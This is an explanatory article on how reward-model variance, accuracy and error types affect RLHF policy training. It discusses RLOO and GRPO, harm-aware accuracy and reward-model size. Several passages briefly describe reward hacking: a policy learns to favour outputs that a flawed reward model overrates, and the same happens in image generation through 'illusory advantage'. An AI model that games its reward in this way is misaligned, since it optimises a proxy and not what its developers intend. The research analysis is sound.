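| Reward model in Razin and colleagues | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's outputs | Accuracy, UltraFeedback outputs |
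|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold evaluator | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was trained with RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs to the same prompt. The artificial reward model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate ones. During roughly the first full pass through the training prompts, one proxy even did better than the gold evaluator. Accuracy still mattered with longer training, when the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

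After half a pass over the training data, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is largely due to the artificial model, which was designed to have perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. The correlation for variance also varied, and was only 0.26 to 0.41 in three similar experiments with a 1-billion-parameter policy.

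### Different policies need different reward models

Reward variance depends on what a policy writes, so the same reward model can produce different variance for different policies. Suppose two kinds of answer are good, but one reward model gives a high score only to answers that work through an example, and another only to answers that state a general rule. A policy that almost never gives examples will get nearly the same score from the first reward model every time and learn little, but it will learn quickly from the second. For a policy with the opposite habit, the first reward model is better. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which two reward models are each far better than the other for a different group of policies.

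They also trained several small policies with four public reward models. The 8-billion-parameter RM-Tulu-V2 produced the largest gain in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy that the researchers had fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, at 0.320 compared with 0.280 for the runner-up. In Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, it produced the smallest gain of the four, at 0.097 compared with 0.124 for the best. This sensitivity to the policy may partly explain why, in *RewardBench 2*, reward models often failed with policies from a different lineage.

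High variance alone was not enough. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most in training. But it ranked only 64% to 68% of the policies' outputs correctly, and it never produced the largest gain in gold score in these runs.

### When training divides by the spread

GRPO does not use raw scores. For each prompt, it subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains each of the three outputs in the example once, the results are:

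| After GRPO's rescaling | Worst output | Middle output | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Reward model A | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Reward model B | −0.46 | −0.93 | 1.39 |

The signals for the best output, which differed 60-fold, are now 1.22 for A and 1.39 for B. A now gives the same signal as the true reward, because its scores were a compressed copy of it. Part of B's signal goes into pushing down the middle output, so the true reward initially rises about a third faster with A. In the Pythia experiment, the artificial reward model multiplied all the scores for a prompt by 0.001. Rescaling would cancel this too, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, but the experiment used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

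Razin and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the 1-billion-parameter experiment with a different way of putting reward models on a common scale, and variance still correlated positively with the gain in gold score, at 0.28. But they divided each reward model's scores by the same number on every prompt, which can't restore the signal on prompts where the scores are nearly tied.

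With GRPO, the best of the four public reward models still varied between policies. RM-Tulu-V2 no longer led on the fine-tuned Llama policy. It finished last at 0.274, while the others scored 0.279 to 0.290, but those gaps are within the variation between runs. For a Pythia policy, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest gain. These results suggest that differences in variance matter less under GRPO, at least among reward models whose variance is not extremely low.

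Their stronger reply is that when the scores for a prompt are nearly tied, small errors can be as large as the real differences, and stretching the scores stretches the errors too. Suppose A's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. A will then rank the middle output above the best one 24% of the time, and error will make up 60% of the spread that GRPO scales up. The same errors would make up about 0.05% of the spread in B's scores. Under GRPO, low variance therefore makes training noisy more than slow.

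*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) provides evidence that this happens in practice. It compares 8-billion-parameter Llama policies trained using a Bradley-Terry reward model, with and without the division. Leaving it out raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its score on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2 from 61.1% to 68.1%. A language model judged both tests. In mathematics, where each answer was either right or wrong, the division made little difference. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) traces reward hacking in image generation to the same cause. When a group of images has nearly identical scores, the division turns trivial differences into strong training signals, which the paper calls "illusory advantage".

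*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and spreads the scores further apart. The method maximizes the variance of the scores while keeping their order, average and permitted range. With a range of 0 to 1, A's scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 become 0, 0.53 and 1, almost the true rewards. They report considerably faster training than with ordinary GRPO. But the method relies on the order being right, so it would magnify any mistakes in the ranking of nearly tied outputs.

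### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Even a reward model with ample variance makes mistakes, and the sequel, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examines how different mistakes affect a policy. In one of its simulations, the policy writes the best output (true reward 1) 5% of the time, a mediocre output (0.8) 50% of the time, and each of three bad outputs (−1) 15% of the time, so the average reward is zero. With correct scores, the gradient is 0.05 on the best output, 0.40 on the mediocre one and −0.15 on each bad one. The table shows how three kinds of mistake change these gradients.

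| Mistake | Score given | Gradient on that output | Gradient on the best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: a bad output scores slightly too high | −0.5 instead of −1 | −0.09 instead of −0.15 | 0.046 instead of 0.05 |
| Harmful: a bad output scores as well as the mediocre one | 0.8 instead of −1 | +0.08 instead of −0.15 | 0.037 instead of 0.05 |
| Helpful: the mediocre output scores as badly as the bad ones | −1 instead of 0.8 | −0.05 instead of +0.40 | 0.095 instead of 0.05 |

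The harmless mistake leaves the bad output below the average score, so training still makes it less likely. A mistake about an output that the policy almost never writes is also harmless, because the gradient is scaled by the probability of writing that output. The harmful mistake makes training temporarily favour a bad output over the best one, which slows learning even though the best output still has the highest score. If the bad output scored higher than the best one, the policy could end up writing it all the time, as in ordinary reward hacking.

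The helpful mistake works because it keeps the policy from getting stuck on a mediocre output. With correct scores, the mediocre output's logit grows eight times as fast as the best output's, since the policy writes it ten times as often. In the simulation, the policy soon writes little else, and the reward then hardly varies, so learning stalls. When the mediocre output is scored −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. The correct scores have the higher initial variance, 0.82 compared with 0.19, so initial variance did not predict which reward would work better.

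Under the helpful mistake, the same gradients make the true reward dip slightly at first because the policy gives up an output worth 0.8, so a short run could end before any benefit appeared. The proven advantage also grows slowly. Each thousandfold drop in the initial probability of the best output increases the guaranteed ratio between the two training times by only about 70%, although the real ratio may be larger.

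The calculation also assumes that training on one output doesn't affect the others. In a real network, making a mediocre output more likely usually makes similar, better outputs more likely too. The paper shows that when the mediocre and best outputs are very similar, the policy may need to be rewarded for the mediocre output to reach the best output.

The stalling also occurred in a real language model, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained to follow two checkable formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each sometimes led the policy to learn only the easy one. Giving a point only for following both let it learn both in about half of the runs. In the other half it learned neither, probably because it too rarely followed both rules by chance.

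### An accuracy measure that overlooks harmless errors

The follow-up paper uses this classification to define a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. A reward model gets a pair right if it ranks the preferred output higher, as usual, or if it scores the rejected output below the average score of the policy's outputs for that prompt. In the second case, training is unlikely to make the rejected output more common. Calculating the measure requires sampling outputs from the policy, ten per prompt in the experiment, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

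The researchers used RLOO to train four policies against each of 13 public reward models, repeated every run three times, and used ArmoRM as the gold evaluator. The table shows the rank correlation between each kind of accuracy and the gain in gold score, calculated from the paper's published figures.

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Instruct, 3 billion | 0.14 | 0.29 |
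| Llama 3.2 Instruct, 1 billion | −0.11 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3 Base, 1.7 billion | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better for the two Llama policies and made almost no difference for the other two. A further version, which gave more weight to outputs the policy was likely to write, brought no consistent improvement. When the researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, the correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the correlations can stay weak or negative, and conclude that reliable evaluation of reward models remains an open problem.

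A reward model's score on any fixed set of pairs can fail to predict how it will affect a particular policy. The 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, which had an ordinary accuracy of 82.8%, gave the OLMo policy the largest gain of the 13 reward models, but it made the smaller Llama policy and the Qwen policy far worse than before training.

### Accuracy, variance and errors as reward models grow

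Adding parameters to a reward model may change its accuracy, variance and the kind of mistakes it makes, but these may not all improve together. Six of the sequel's 13 reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so the results can also be used to compare model sizes, although the paper doesn't discuss them that way.

| Skywork reward model | Accuracy | Gain, Llama 3B | Gain, Llama 1B | Gain, OLMo 1B | Gain, Qwen 1.7B |
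|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 80.2% | 0.277 | 0.384 | 0.238 | 2.200 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 82.6% | 0.272 | 0.390 | 0.241 | 2.203 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 84.4% | 0.268 | 0.383 | 0.225 | 2.201 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 83.4% | 0.281 | 0.389 | 0.226 | 2.214 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 80.6% | 0.286 | 0.390 | 0.234 | 2.213 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 79.6% | 0.238 | 0.362 | 0.213 | 2.179 |

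Among the Qwen3 reward models, a 13-fold increase in size raised accuracy by about three points and had almost no effect on the policies. The 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model did worse than the 1-billion-parameter one with all four policies, even though it scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and the smaller model scored 64.4. One possible reason is that ArmoRM rewards different qualities from the larger model, which agreed with ArmoRM on slightly fewer pairs than the smaller one did. But all four policies also had lower win rates with the larger reward model under a GPT judge, although the gap was less than half a percentage point for OLMo and Qwen.

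These policies were small and trained for only two passes through fewer than 10,000 prompts. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the size of the proxy mattered only after the policy had moved some distance from its starting point. The Skywork results may therefore reflect the early phase of training, when a larger reward model has little advantage, more than its resistance to over-optimisation later.

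In theory, a larger reward model's scores could have either higher or lower variance. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss pushes two outputs' scores far apart when people nearly always prefer the same one, and close together when people are evenly split. If a larger network recognises more clear-cut cases, such as factual errors, its scores should spread out. If it instead learns that people are divided over matters of taste, it should score such outputs more similarly, which would give the policy less to learn from on the prompts where taste matters most.

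No published experiment appears to have measured reward variance across reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. RewardDance's variance plots mix many prompts and training steps, so they show a different quantity. Among the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, the two with 2 billion parameters had the highest and the lowest variance for every policy, and the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between. The four models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a developer can't infer a reward model's variance from its parameter count.
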